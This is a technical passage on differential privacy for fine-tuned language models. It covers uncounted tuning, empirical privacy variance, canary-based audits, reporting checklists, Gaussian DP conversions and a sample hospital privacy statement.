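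The argument against leaving the parameter search out of the privacy accounting is that the stated ε does not cover the model the paper presents. A hospital that copies the whole procedure, including the search, gets a weaker guarantee than the paper reports. Comparisons between methods can also mislead, because a method with more settings to tune gains more from an uncounted search. For example, the automatic clipping of Wei and colleagues barely beat DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 until they counted the search.

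Leaving tuning out of the privacy guarantee is defensible for a comparison on public benchmarks if every method gets the same search and the paper says so, but not for a model trained on real patients' records and then released. Papernot and Steinke suggest stating two guarantees, one for the training run and one for the whole procedure. For the logarithmic search above, these would be ε = 3 and ε = 5.6.

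## Why equal epsilon and delta can leak different amounts

Two models trained on the same data, with the same ε and δ computed by the same accountant, can still differ widely in how much of their training text they reproduce. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Empirical Privacy Variance* by fine-tuning language models with dozens of combinations of batch size, number of steps and learning rate. For each combination, they computed the noise multiplier σ that gives the same (ε, δ).

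### The experiments

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2 on 33,508 Enron emails and looked for 13 strings that recur in them, mostly signature blocks, recipient lists and forwarding lines with employees' names. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 on TOFU, a public set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, where the secret was an author's genre. In some runs they added paraphrases to make TOFU up to four times as large.

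They used ε = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 with δ = n^−1.1, and kept the clipping norm fixed because changing it within the usual range made little difference. They discarded every model that achieved less than 90% of the best model's improvement over the pretrained one, so poor training does not explain the differences. Their measures of memorization were:

- Compression: the length of a secret divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. At a score of 2, a prompt half as long as the secret is enough.
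- Verbatim recall: how often the model completes a secret exactly when given its beginning.
- Attribute inference: the share of authors whose genre appears in at least one of ten answers.

At ε = 8, some settings gave a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters that revealed over 80% of the genres. Other settings with the same guarantee gave models that revealed few. (Before fine-tuning, the model named 13.5% of them correctly.) The spread grew with ε, with the size of the model and with the number of times a secret occurred. For GPT-2 on the Enron emails, the standard deviation of the compression score was:

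| ε | Small model, across settings | Small model, across random seeds | Large model, across settings | Large model, across random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.31 |

Chance in training therefore accounts for some of the variation, but usually about half as much as the choice of settings.

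These results don't violate the DP guarantee, because it covers one email and the secrets recur across many. The rarest Enron string appears in 24 emails and the most common in 925. Under the group rule, ε = 8 for one email becomes ε = 192 for 24 emails, which gives no meaningful protection. The experiments show that ε did not predict how much of this repeated text the models revealed, but they provide much less evidence about a secret that occurs once.

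### Which settings leak more

Hu and colleagues fitted a linear regression of the memorization score on the logarithms of the three settings. They did this for the small GPT-2 at ε = 4 (92 runs, compression score) and for Llama 2 at ε = 16 (114 runs, attribute inference). The two scores have different scales, so the columns are not comparable with each other:

| Setting | GPT-2 on Enron | Llama 2 on TOFU |
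|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.13 | 0.029 |
| Number of steps | 0.37 | 0.048 |
| Learning rate | 0.51 | 0.068 |

All six coefficients are positive and highly significant. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the learning rate raises GPT-2's compression score by about 0.35, doubling the steps by 0.26 and doubling the batch size by 0.09. A second regression replaced batch size and steps with their product, the number of examples processed. On Enron, its coefficients were 0.22 for the product and 0.53 for the learning rate. On TOFU, they were 0.039 and 0.066.

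These results lead to three rules for predicting which of two settings with the same ε and δ will leak less:

1. If no setting is higher and at least one is lower, expect less leakage.
2. At the same learning rate and the same number of examples processed, prefer the larger batch with fewer steps.
3. If batch size × steps × learning rate is the same, prefer the lower learning rate.

The rules predicted the less leaky model much better than chance in nearly all of the tests, including at values of ε that the regressions had not used. Hu and colleagues then combined the rules into a selection procedure. Among models that meet a minimum accuracy, it applies the third rule, then the second, then the first, and takes the least accurate model that remains. In almost every test, the chosen model was closer to the least leaky one than the most accurate model was.

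The usual ways to improve accuracy at a fixed ε are larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates, and each increased memorization. The second rule sacrifices the least accuracy, since a larger batch at a fixed number of epochs can also improve accuracy if enough steps remain.

### Two candidate explanations

The first hypothesis is that the real ε, the smallest value that holds for the finished model, falls below the accountant's ε by more in some runs than in others. The accountant's ε covers an attacker who sees every update. If the trainer releases only the final model, noise from later steps can hide an example's effect on earlier steps, so the real ε may be lower. The learning rate could affect the size of this gap, even though the accountant's ε does not depend on it. This is hard to test by calculation because most existing analyses of the final model assume convex or smooth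 losses, and many require changes to DP-SGD.

The second hypothesis is that runs sharing one (ε, δ) pair have different privacy profiles. Hu and colleagues computed the profiles of three runs with 180,000 records and batches of 4,096, all with exactly ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The last two columns of the table follow from the settings and from the rough formula for μ given earlier:

| Steps | σ | Average uses of one record | Rough μ |
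|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.80 | 3.4 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 11 | 0.71 |
| 2,000 | 1.43 | 46 | 0.81 |

The three curves cross only at ε = 4, δ = 10⁻⁶. The run with 2,000 steps has the smallest ε when δ is below 10⁻⁶ and the largest when δ is above it.

Hu and colleagues do not explain the direction of this pattern, but chance in the sampling probably accounts for much of it. In the short training run, a record usually enters about three batches, but occasionally it enters eight or nine with little noise to hide it. These rare cases produce large privacy losses, which dominate when δ is tiny. In the long training run, a record almost always enters close to 46 batches, so extreme losses are rarer but the typical loss is higher. An attacker who accepts almost no false accusations would therefore do better against the short run, and one who tolerates more would do better against the long run.

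If memorization depends on the typical privacy loss, crossing privacy profiles could explain why more steps are associated with more memorization. They cannot explain the effect of the learning rate, which had the largest coefficient, because the privacy profile of a DP-SGD run does not depend on the learning rate.

The sampling method may add to the differences. Hu and colleagues shuffled their data but calculated σ for Poisson sampling. Models with equal ε under Poisson sampling need not have equal ε under shuffling, because the increase in ε from shuffling depends on σ and the number of epochs. Hu and colleagues argue that the mismatch does not affect the comparison because every model has the same target, but that target assumes Poisson sampling. If we ignore the privacy gained from random sampling, the runs above with 150 and 2,000 steps would have ε of about 13 and 33.

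### How an audit turns attacks into a lower bound

An audit attacks a trained model to estimate its real ε from below. The basic version needs many training runs:

1. Choose a canary, a record that is easy to recognize, and train many models with it and many without it.
2. Give each model a score, such as how well it predicts the canary, and guess "member" when the score passes a threshold.
3. Count the errors and compute upper confidence limits for the false positive rate (α) and the false negative rate (β).
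4. Find the smallest ε that would allow error rates this low:

ε ≥ max{ln((1 − α − δ)/β), ln((1 − β − δ)/α), 0}

Suppose the attack correctly flags 200 of 1,000 models trained with the canary and wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 trained without it. With 95% joint confidence, the false positive rate α is at most 1.83% and the false negative rate β is at most 82.4%. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives ε ≥ 2.3. If the auditor can assume Gaussian DP, the same errors give μ ≥ 1.16, which converts to ε ≥ 5.2 at the same δ. The second bound is higher because it uses the whole Gaussian profile, but it is valid only if that profile fits the training procedure.

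Auditing a large language model with thousands of training runs is too expensive, so auditors can use a single run instead. They flip a coin to decide whether to include each of many canaries in the training data, train the model once, and guess which canaries it saw. Ignoring δ, at most 73% of guesses can be correct on average when ε = 1, and at most 98% when ε = 4. With few guesses, even a perfect score gives only a weak lower bound on ε. For example, 100 correct guesses out of 100 show only that ε is at least 2.99, at 99% confidence and δ = 10⁻⁵.

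Many published bounds are too high because auditors often try several thresholds on the same scores and report the best bound without correcting for the choice (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026, *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*). In the paper's simulations with a nominal error rate of 5%, this procedure gave a bound above the true value in up to 19.4% of audits. Recomputing published audits with valid methods lowered the bounds by 5% to 93%. For an image classifier with a fine-tuned last layer, the bound fell from 0.63 to 0.16 at a stated ε of 1, and from 9.14 to 8.06 at a stated ε of 10.

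### Audits of fine-tuned language models

*Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 canaries, half of them inserted into the training data, to audit models trained at ε = 4. The best canaries usually ended in a new token that appeared nowhere else in the data. The attacker saw only the probabilities that the finished model assigned to text. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* instead tested identifiers that occur naturally in the data.

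| Audited model | Stated ε | Audited lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small with LoRA, restaurant data | 4 | 1.24 |
| GPT-2 XL, chat data | 4 | 1.29 |
| GPT-2 small, chat data, 1,000 steps | 4 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 small, chat data, 10 steps | 4 | 0 |
| Pythia 160M, chat data | 4 | 0.40 |
| Pythia with about a billion parameters, *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) | 5 | 0.086 |

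The low values do not show that the real ε is close to 1, because the measured bound depends heavily on the attack. In the same four experiments, Panda and colleagues' random canaries gave an average bound of only 0.09, while the new-token canaries gave 0.97. Attackers with more access also come much closer to the theoretical ε. In *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), a one-run audit of DP-SGD with access to the training process reached 63% to 84% of it.

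In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) made stronger canaries by prompting a language model to write unusual emails at a high sampling temperature. They planted these in the Enron data and fine-tuned Gemma 3 on it. In some private runs, only these canaries revealed significant leakage. Every other type gave an estimated μ below 1.35, which they consider insignificant.

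A trainer can also lower the audited ε without changing the provable one. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* describes a filter that removes suspicious examples during training. It scores each example using only that example and the privately trained model, so the provable ε stays the same. The filter reduced the audited ε to about 0 in a broad set of existing tests, with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas audits of ordinary DP-SGD can come within 30% of the provable value. The filter may reduce the real ε, or the tests may be unable to detect what still leaks.

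Hu and colleagues tested their first hypothesis by using Panda and colleagues' method to audit the small GPT-2 at seven settings, with four random seeds each. The audited ε varied between settings with the same stated ε, as the hypothesis predicts. But at ε = 8 its rank correlation with the compression score was −0.13, or −0.29 when they used the most exposed secret instead of the average, so an audit would not have identified the models that reproduced the most text.

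The audited ε instead tracked how well the model had learned, with a correlation of −0.71 with test loss. When Hu and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.001 and then 0.003, the compression score rose each time, but the audited ε fell at the last step, where the test loss got worse. The attack relies on the loss, so a poorly trained model looks more private. Seven settings and a weak audit are not enough to determine whether the real ε would predict memorization better.

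### Epsilon as a legal or corporate threshold

For a single release with Laplace or Gaussian noise, ε (with δ fixed) determines the noise, and a smaller ε always means more of it. In DP-SGD, many settings give the same ε, and a model with ε = 6 could reproduce more secrets than one with ε = 8. So a regulator who tests one model at ε = 8 and finds its leakage acceptable can't assume the same of every model with ε up to 8. Hu and colleagues therefore warn policymakers against treating ε as a certificate. To set a threshold from tests, a regulator would have to test many settings at each ε and use the one that leaks most.

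DP limits the influence of any one record, but it does not guarantee low memorization scores. If a phone number appears in 24 emails, a model can still memorize it when any one of them is removed from the training data. Hu and colleagues accept this point, and consider the gap between what DP guarantees and how they measured privacy the most important lesson of their work.

However, DP does limit the memorization of single records. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) uses a different score, which measures how much more often a model gets an example right when that example is in its training data. It proves that for δ = 0 this score is at most 1 − e^(−ε). That limit is 9.5% at ε = 0.1, 63% at ε = 1 and 98% at ε = 4, so it is too loose to help at common values of ε, but actual memorization can be far lower. Google tested about a million training samples and found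 no verbatim memorization in *VaultGemma*, trained at ε = 2, while every non-private Gemma model had some.

The reply is right about the guarantee, but it doesn't justify a policy that uses ε to predict leaked phone numbers. A legal threshold makes sense as a limit on one record's influence, provided it also fixes δ, the unit of privacy, the neighbouring convention and the sampling method. If the concern is information about a person that recurs across records, the unit has to cover all of those records, which can be hard to arrange. An email has one sender but often several recipients, and it may quote other people. This is one reason Hu and colleagues used a single email as the unit.

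When the sensitive information is known in advance, they recommend limiting both the formal guarantee and the measured leakage. A hospital could cap ε and also test the model for patients' names and record numbers before releasing it. The test results need protection too, because they come from the private records.

An audit is better suited to checking whether the software delivers its stated guarantee. A valid lower bound above the stated ε is strong evidence of an error. *Let's Ask Gauss* tests one such error, in which the noise is scaled for half the clipping norm in use. A bound below the stated ε doesn't prove compliance. Dorseuil and colleagues calculate that auditors who choose the threshold after seeing the scores could wrongly accuse a compliant company in up to one audit in five. They recommend fixing the method in advance, for example by splitting the scores into five parts, choosing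 a threshold on one part and computing the bound on the other four, with a correction for repeating this five times.

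## Reporting and comparing private models

Readers usually compare private models by their ε values, but two similar values can come with very different guarantees. Suppose two teams fine-tune the same language model on the same 100,000 messages from a clinic's 5,000 patients, who wrote 20 messages each. Team A reports ε = 6 and Team B reports ε = 8, so Team A's model looks more private. Their methods also differ in six other ways:

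| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| δ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |
| One record | all of one patient's messages | one message |
| Neighbouring datasets | add-or-remove | replace-one |
| Accountant | numerical | Rényi |
| Batches | Poisson sampling | shuffling, with ε computed for Poisson sampling |
| Tuning | 20 runs on the patients' messages, only one counted | public data only |

Team B trained for 900 steps with batches of 4,000 and a noise multiplier σ of about 2, so each message entered 36 batches.

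Both models can be compared on one scale using μ from Gaussian DP, which determines the whole privacy profile of a Gaussian release. A smaller μ means more privacy. The next table treats each run as nearly Gaussian and corrects one difference at a time, keeping the earlier corrections.

| Correction | Team A | Team B | More private |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (stated ε) | ε = 6 | ε = 8 | A |
| Allow for δ by converting to μ | 1.31 | 1.26 | B |
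| Use a numerical accountant for both | 1.31 | 1.2 | B |
| Use add-or-remove for both | 1.31 | 0.65 | B |
| Give no credit for shuffling | 1.31 | 3.0 | A |
| Count all tuning runs | 5.9 | 3.0 | B |
| Protect all of a patient's messages | 5.9 | 60 | A |

Team B's μ of 3.0 is √36/2, the value for a fixed order. That is the lowest μ Team B can prove, but the real leakage may be much lower. Counting 20 runs multiplies Team A's μ by √20, and protecting a group of 20 messages multiplies Team B's μ by 20.

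Four of the six corrections change the ranking, and the neighbouring convention would also have changed it if applied first. Only the accountant makes too little difference to matter here. After all six corrections, Team A is ahead, as the raw ε values suggested, but neither guarantee offers much protection. At μ = 5.9, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of patients outside the data could correctly identify over 99.9% of the patients in it.

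### The reporting checklist

To make such differences visible, Ponomareva and colleagues ask authors to state:

1. The setting, meaning who holds the raw data and who adds the noise. In central DP, a trusted trainer does both. In local DP, each device adds noise before it sends anything.
2. Which uses of the data the guarantee covers: one training run, or also tuning, the choice of a checkpoint and evaluation.
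3. What the mechanism outputs, such as every noisy update or only the final weights.
4. The unit of privacy.
5. The neighbouring convention.
6. The accounting method, such as Rényi or numerical.
7. The assumptions behind the accounting, and whether the training code meets them.
8. The formal guarantee for the final model and for the tuning process, such as ε and δ.
9. Where to find the code, which should be open source if possible and use standard DP libraries.

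Team A would have had to report under the second item that its ε covers one run out of 20, and Team B would have had to report its shuffling under the seventh.

The second item covers more than tuning. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens) and batch normalization layers also need adjusting or accounting for. Building a tokenizer from private text uses the private records before training starts. Batch normalization rescales each example using statistics from its whole batch, so one record affects the gradients of others, and clipping each gradient separately no longer limits that record's influence.

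The unit of privacy can also be a user's data from a fixed period. Microsoft has described a guarantee of ε = 4 that covers all of a user's contributions over six months. This is stronger than example-level privacy but weaker than full user-level privacy.

The neighbouring convention often depends on how the code forms batches. Poisson sampling fits the add-or-remove convention, while the standard analysis of drawing a random fixed-size batch for each step uses replace-one. Readers need to know both the convention and the sampling method to check that they are consistent. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend that training software record the accounting parameters automatically and pass them to the privacy accountant, since copying them by hand can introduce mismatches.

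### What the NIST guidelines add

The checklist covers the mathematical guarantee and its accounting, while *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole system around them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the guidelines as SP 800-226 in March 2025, after a draft in December 2023, to carry out part of the October 2023 executive order on AI.

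The guidelines are for people who must judge other people's claims. NIST gives the example of a software vendor promising that nobody could re-identify a person in a database, and notes that a lack of standards makes such promises hard to assess.

Near and colleagues arrange the factors to check in a "differential privacy pyramid", with the privacy parameters at the top and data collection at the base. Each level depends on the ones below it. A small ε gives patients little protection if contractors can read the raw letters on an unsecured server, or if a bug makes the noise predictable. They also describe "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes in turning the mathematics into software.

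For a fine-tuned model, the guidelines add questions about who could read the training data, how long the trainer kept it, and whether anyone tested the code that adds the noise. The answers do not affect the ε that a privacy accountant computes.

### Recent papers against the checklist

Three recent fine-tuning papers cover most of the checklist:

| | Dadsetan and Rudzicz | Rehn and colleagues | Ramesh and colleagues |
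|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 5.4 and 6.7 | 0.25 to 8 | 8 and 16 |
| δ | 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁶ for two larger datasets | 10⁻⁵ | n^−1.1 |
| One record | one "element" | one training example | a 512-token sequence or a document |
| Neighbouring datasets | add-or-remove | add-or-remove | add-or-remove |
| Accountant | numerical | numerical | numerical |
| Sampling | Poisson | Poisson | random sampling assumed |
| Tuning | one threshold, chosen on film reviews | a grid of up to 640 settings | not mentioned with the guarantee |

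All three use a numerical accountant and the same neighbouring convention, so their ε values are easier to compare than those of older papers. The remaining obstacles to comparison are mainly the unit of privacy and tuning.

Ramesh and colleagues describe the privacy unit as a sequence of 512 tokens in one place and as a whole document in another. Both can be true only if the code keeps a single sequence from each article. The number of sequences per article also affects δ, which they set to n^−1.1, where n is the number of sequences. With one sequence for each of the 20,355 articles, δ is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, but with three it is 5 × 10⁻⁶. Reporting n would show how many sequences they kept.

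The large search by Rehn and colleagues was harmless because their benchmarks are public, but repeating it on private records would use a lot of privacy budget. If each of 640 runs has ε = 0.25 and behaves like a Gaussian release, their combined ε is about 9.5.

Dadsetan and Rudzicz report a saving in ε of up to 1.64, which needs careful interpretation. Their method removes some of the noise from each update after DP-SGD has added it, which doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. It matched the accuracy of ordinary DP training in fewer steps, and they calculated the saving in ε from the steps saved. A trainer gets that saving only by fixing the shorter run in advance, because choosing when to stop by checking accuracy on private records uses those records again. Their search for a threshold is a smaller concern, because they tried four values on one dataset and reused the best one on the others.

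A fourth paper, *JUMP* (2026), presents a membership inference attack on fine-tuned diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in many masked words at once. The paper also tests the attack against private training at δ = 10⁻⁵ and C = 1. The attack's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random text outside the training set, so 0.5 is chance. Lower perplexity is better.

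| Training | AUC | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Without DP | 0.675 | 4.66 |
| ε = 20 | 0.520 | 7.05 |
| ε = 10 | 0.514 | 7.89 |
| ε = 1 | 0.502 | 18.67 |
| ε = 0.01 | 0.529 | 55.77 |

The paper cautions, in a note on its accounting, that readers should not take these results as certification for production use. The caution is sensible, because the attack scores can't rank the guarantees. The model with the strictest guarantee, ε = 0.01, has the highest AUC of the four private models, although that guarantee limits the AUC to about 0.503. Chance, or some difference between the two groups of texts, probably explains the excess. Someone with only the attack results might also conclude that ε = 20 and ε = 1 protect equally well, although their formal guarantees differ greatly.

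### Gaussian DP as the reported number

Gomez and colleagues propose reporting μ as the main measure of privacy. Values of ε are comparable only at the same δ, and δ usually changes with the size of the dataset. A single μ also describes the whole privacy profile of most DP-SGD runs almost exactly.

Their proposal starts from the trade-off function f. For any false positive rate α, f(α) is the lowest false negative rate that any attack can reach, meaning the smallest share of members it must miss. Gaussian DP with parameter μ guarantees that this share is at least

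f_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

where Φ is the normal probability function from earlier and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. At μ = 1 and α = 1%, for example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ(1.33) is 0.908. Every attack misses at least 90.8% of members, so the true positive rate is at most 9.2%.

Getting μ from an accountant takes three steps:

1. Compute the privacy profile of the run with a numerical accountant and convert it to the trade-off function. The result is a curve made of straight segments that meet at points (αᵢ, βᵢ), where βᵢ is the false negative rate at αᵢ.
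2. At each point, compute Φ⁻¹(1 − αᵢ) − Φ⁻¹(βᵢ), the μ of the Gaussian curve that passes through it.
3. Report the largest value.

A point with a 1% false positive rate and a 90% false negative rate gives 2.33 − 1.28 = 1.05. If every other point gives a smaller value, the run satisfies Gaussian DP with μ = 1.05. Taking the largest value keeps the Gaussian curve on or below the real one, so the reported μ may overstate the privacy loss but won't understate it. Once the accountant has produced the curve, the last two steps take microseconds.

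### The regret test

A safe μ can still exaggerate the risk if the real curve has a different shape. Gomez and colleagues measure the mismatch with a number they call regret. It is the smallest κ for which

f(α + κ) − κ ≤ f_μ(α) for every α

Regret is how far the real curve must shift, equally left and down, until no part of it lies above the Gaussian curve. The attacker's advantage (TPR minus FPR) differs between the two curves by at most twice the regret. Gomez and colleagues accept a regret below 0.01, so the Gaussian curve overstates the advantage by at most two percentage points.

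For a published image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the regret was 0.001 for μ and 0.217 for the (ε, δ) pair. The pair alone limits an attacker's advantage only to almost 100 percentage points, while the real limit is about 57.

The regret falls as the noise multiplier σ and the number of steps rise, but it varies less regularly with the sampling rate. As a rule of thumb, Gomez and colleagues found that any DP-SGD run with σ of at least 2 and at least 400 steps has a regret below 0.01. The rule assumes the add-or-remove convention and true Poisson sampling.

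Many fine-tuning runs fall outside this rule. The restaurant example from earlier sections has σ = 1.2 and 390 steps, and Dadsetan and Rudzicz train for 400 steps on film reviews with settings that imply a σ of only about 0.7. The rule is sufficient but not necessary, so such runs may still pass, but researchers should compute the regret to find out. The test takes milliseconds, and Gomez and colleagues provide a Python package for it.

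### Converting epsilon and delta to μ

For papers that give only ε and δ, Gomez and colleagues provide a conversion table. These are its main rows:

| ε | μ at δ = 10⁻⁵ | μ at δ = 10⁻⁶ | μ at δ = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.31 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 1.67 | 1.53 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.85 | 1.54 |

A Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, because its Gaussian differential privacy parameter μ is lower (1.26 versus 1.31). Comparing Teams A and B first requires correcting for this difference in δ.

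Each μ also fixes the highest true positive rate that an attacker can reach:

| μ | At 0.1% FPR | At 1% FPR | At 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.7% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.9% |
| 1.5 | 5.6% | 20.4% | 58.7% |
| 2 | 13.8% | 37.2% | 76.4% |

The same figures limit reconstruction and attribute inference if the FPR is read as the chance of guessing correctly without the model. An attacker who could guess a patient's blood type correctly 10% of the time could do so at most 38.9% of the time with a model at μ = 1.

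### Recomputing a published table

To demonstrate their proposal, Gomez and colleagues took the main results of *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* and replaced the ε in each column heading with μ. The μ values in their table are too low. For the CIFAR-10 run at ε = 8, the table gives μ = 1.3, but their text gives 1.57.

The run had σ = 9.4, a sampling rate of 0.328 and 2,000 steps. The rough formula from earlier gives

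μ ≈ 0.328 · √(2,000 · (e^(1/9.4²) − 1)) ≈ 1.56

This formula slightly understates μ, so 1.57 is right. Gomez and colleagues also give an upper bound of 61% on the attacker's true positive rate in this run at a 10% false positive rate, which matches μ = 1.57. At μ = 1.3, the bound would be 51%.

The published table also wrongly uses the same μ for datasets with different values of δ. The table below converts each stated pair separately, with δ = 10⁻⁵ for the two CIFAR datasets and 8 × 10⁻⁷ for ImageNet. The last four columns give accuracy in percent.

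| Stated ε | Published μ | μ, CIFAR | μ, ImageNet | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, fine-tuned | ImageNet, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 56.8 | 94.7 | 70.3 | 84.4 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 65.9 | 95.4 | 74.7 | 85.6 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 73.5 | 96.1 | 79.2 | 86.0 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 1.67 | 1.52 | 81.4 | 96.7 | 81.8 | 86.7 |

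The published values are about 22% too low for the CIFAR datasets, which makes the models look more private than they are. Converting the stated ε and δ gives μ = 1.67, a little above the run's real 1.57, probably because the stated ε came from a looser accountant. At μ = 1.57, the true ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ is about 7.5. Authors should therefore compute μ from the training settings, and convert from ε and δ only when those settings are missing.

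### Objections and limits

Gomez and colleagues note that the definition of Gaussian DP does not involve a limit, and they compute μ from the accountant's curve for the actual number of steps. This is their reply to the common objection that Gaussian DP holds only in the limit of infinitely many steps. Early work did derive μ for DP-SGD in that limit, and the resulting formulas understate the privacy loss, as the rough formula does.

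μ is a valid bound whatever the regret is, so readers can compare two values of μ directly, but they can compare two values of ε only if δ is the same. This answers the objection that μ and the regret together are no simpler than ε and δ.

Some mechanisms have no useful μ. If we know only that a mechanism has a pure guarantee (δ = 0), the best general conversion is μ = −2Φ⁻¹(1/(e^ε + 1)). At ε = 1 this gives μ = 1.23, the same as a Gaussian release with ε of about 5.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, so the conversion makes a strong guarantee look weak. If we know only a single (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero, no finite μ is safe, because the mechanism might publish whole records with probability δ. For the same reason, a pipeline that builds its vocabulary from noisy word counts has no finite μ, even if its DP-SGD step does.

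Report-noisy-max mechanisms, which add noise to several scores and release which option has the highest noisy score, have no known exact privacy curve in general. For these mechanisms, Gomez and colleagues recommend reporting the tightest guarantee available, such as a table of the privacy profile, along with ε at a fixed δ.

Treating the accountant's curve as exact, as Gomez and colleagues do, also limits the computed μ, which holds only down to the smallest false positive rate that the accountant resolves. Accountants cut off the extremely low rates, where Poisson sampling stops helping because only the improbable cases in which a record entered many batches matter. A μ that covered every possible rate would be √T/σ, where T is the number of steps. For the CIFAR-10 run, that is 4.8 instead of 1.57. No attack could be measured at rates below the cut-off, but a careful author can state where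 it is.

A value of μ also does not specify the unit of privacy, the neighbouring convention, the sampling code or the tuning runs, so authors still need the rest of the checklist. It does not predict how much repeated text a model will memorize either.

### A model privacy statement

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a public language model with one billion parameters to draft discharge letters, and gives the model to other hospitals. It could publish this statement:

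| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Setting | The hospital holds the letters and adds the noise during training. |
| Output | The hospital releases only the final weights. The guarantee also covers every intermediate update. |
| One record | One patient. Each patient contributes one letter of at most 1,024 tokens. |
| Neighbouring datasets | Add-or-remove. |
| Guarantee | μ = 0.64, for false positive rates down to 10⁻¹⁰. Equivalently, ε = 3.3 at δ = 10⁻⁷. |
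| Meaning | An attacker who wrongly accuses 1% of other patients can identify at most 5% of the patients in the data. |
| Training | 500 steps of DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of 3, a sampling rate of 0.08 and a clipping norm of 1. |
| Accounting | Numerical, for Poisson sampling, which the training code uses. Without credit for sampling, μ would be 2.1. |
| Choice of δ | The hospital treats fewer than 100,000 patients a year, and this figure is public. |
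| Tuning | The hospital chose all settings on public letters and trained once on its own. The tokenizer is the public model's. |
| Not covered | Facts about a patient that appear in other patients' letters, and access to the original letters. |
| Tests | The hospital prompted the model for patients' names and record numbers before release. It keeps the results private. |
| Code | The hospital publishes its training and accounting code. |

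With a noise multiplier of 3 and 500 steps, the run meets the rule of thumb, so μ describes its privacy profile almost completely. The statement also includes ε and δ because many readers and regulators still expect them.

The hospital should update the statement when it trains again on the same patients. A second model with the same settings would raise the total μ to 0.64 · √2, or about 0.91, which gives an ε of nearly 5 at δ = 10⁻⁷.
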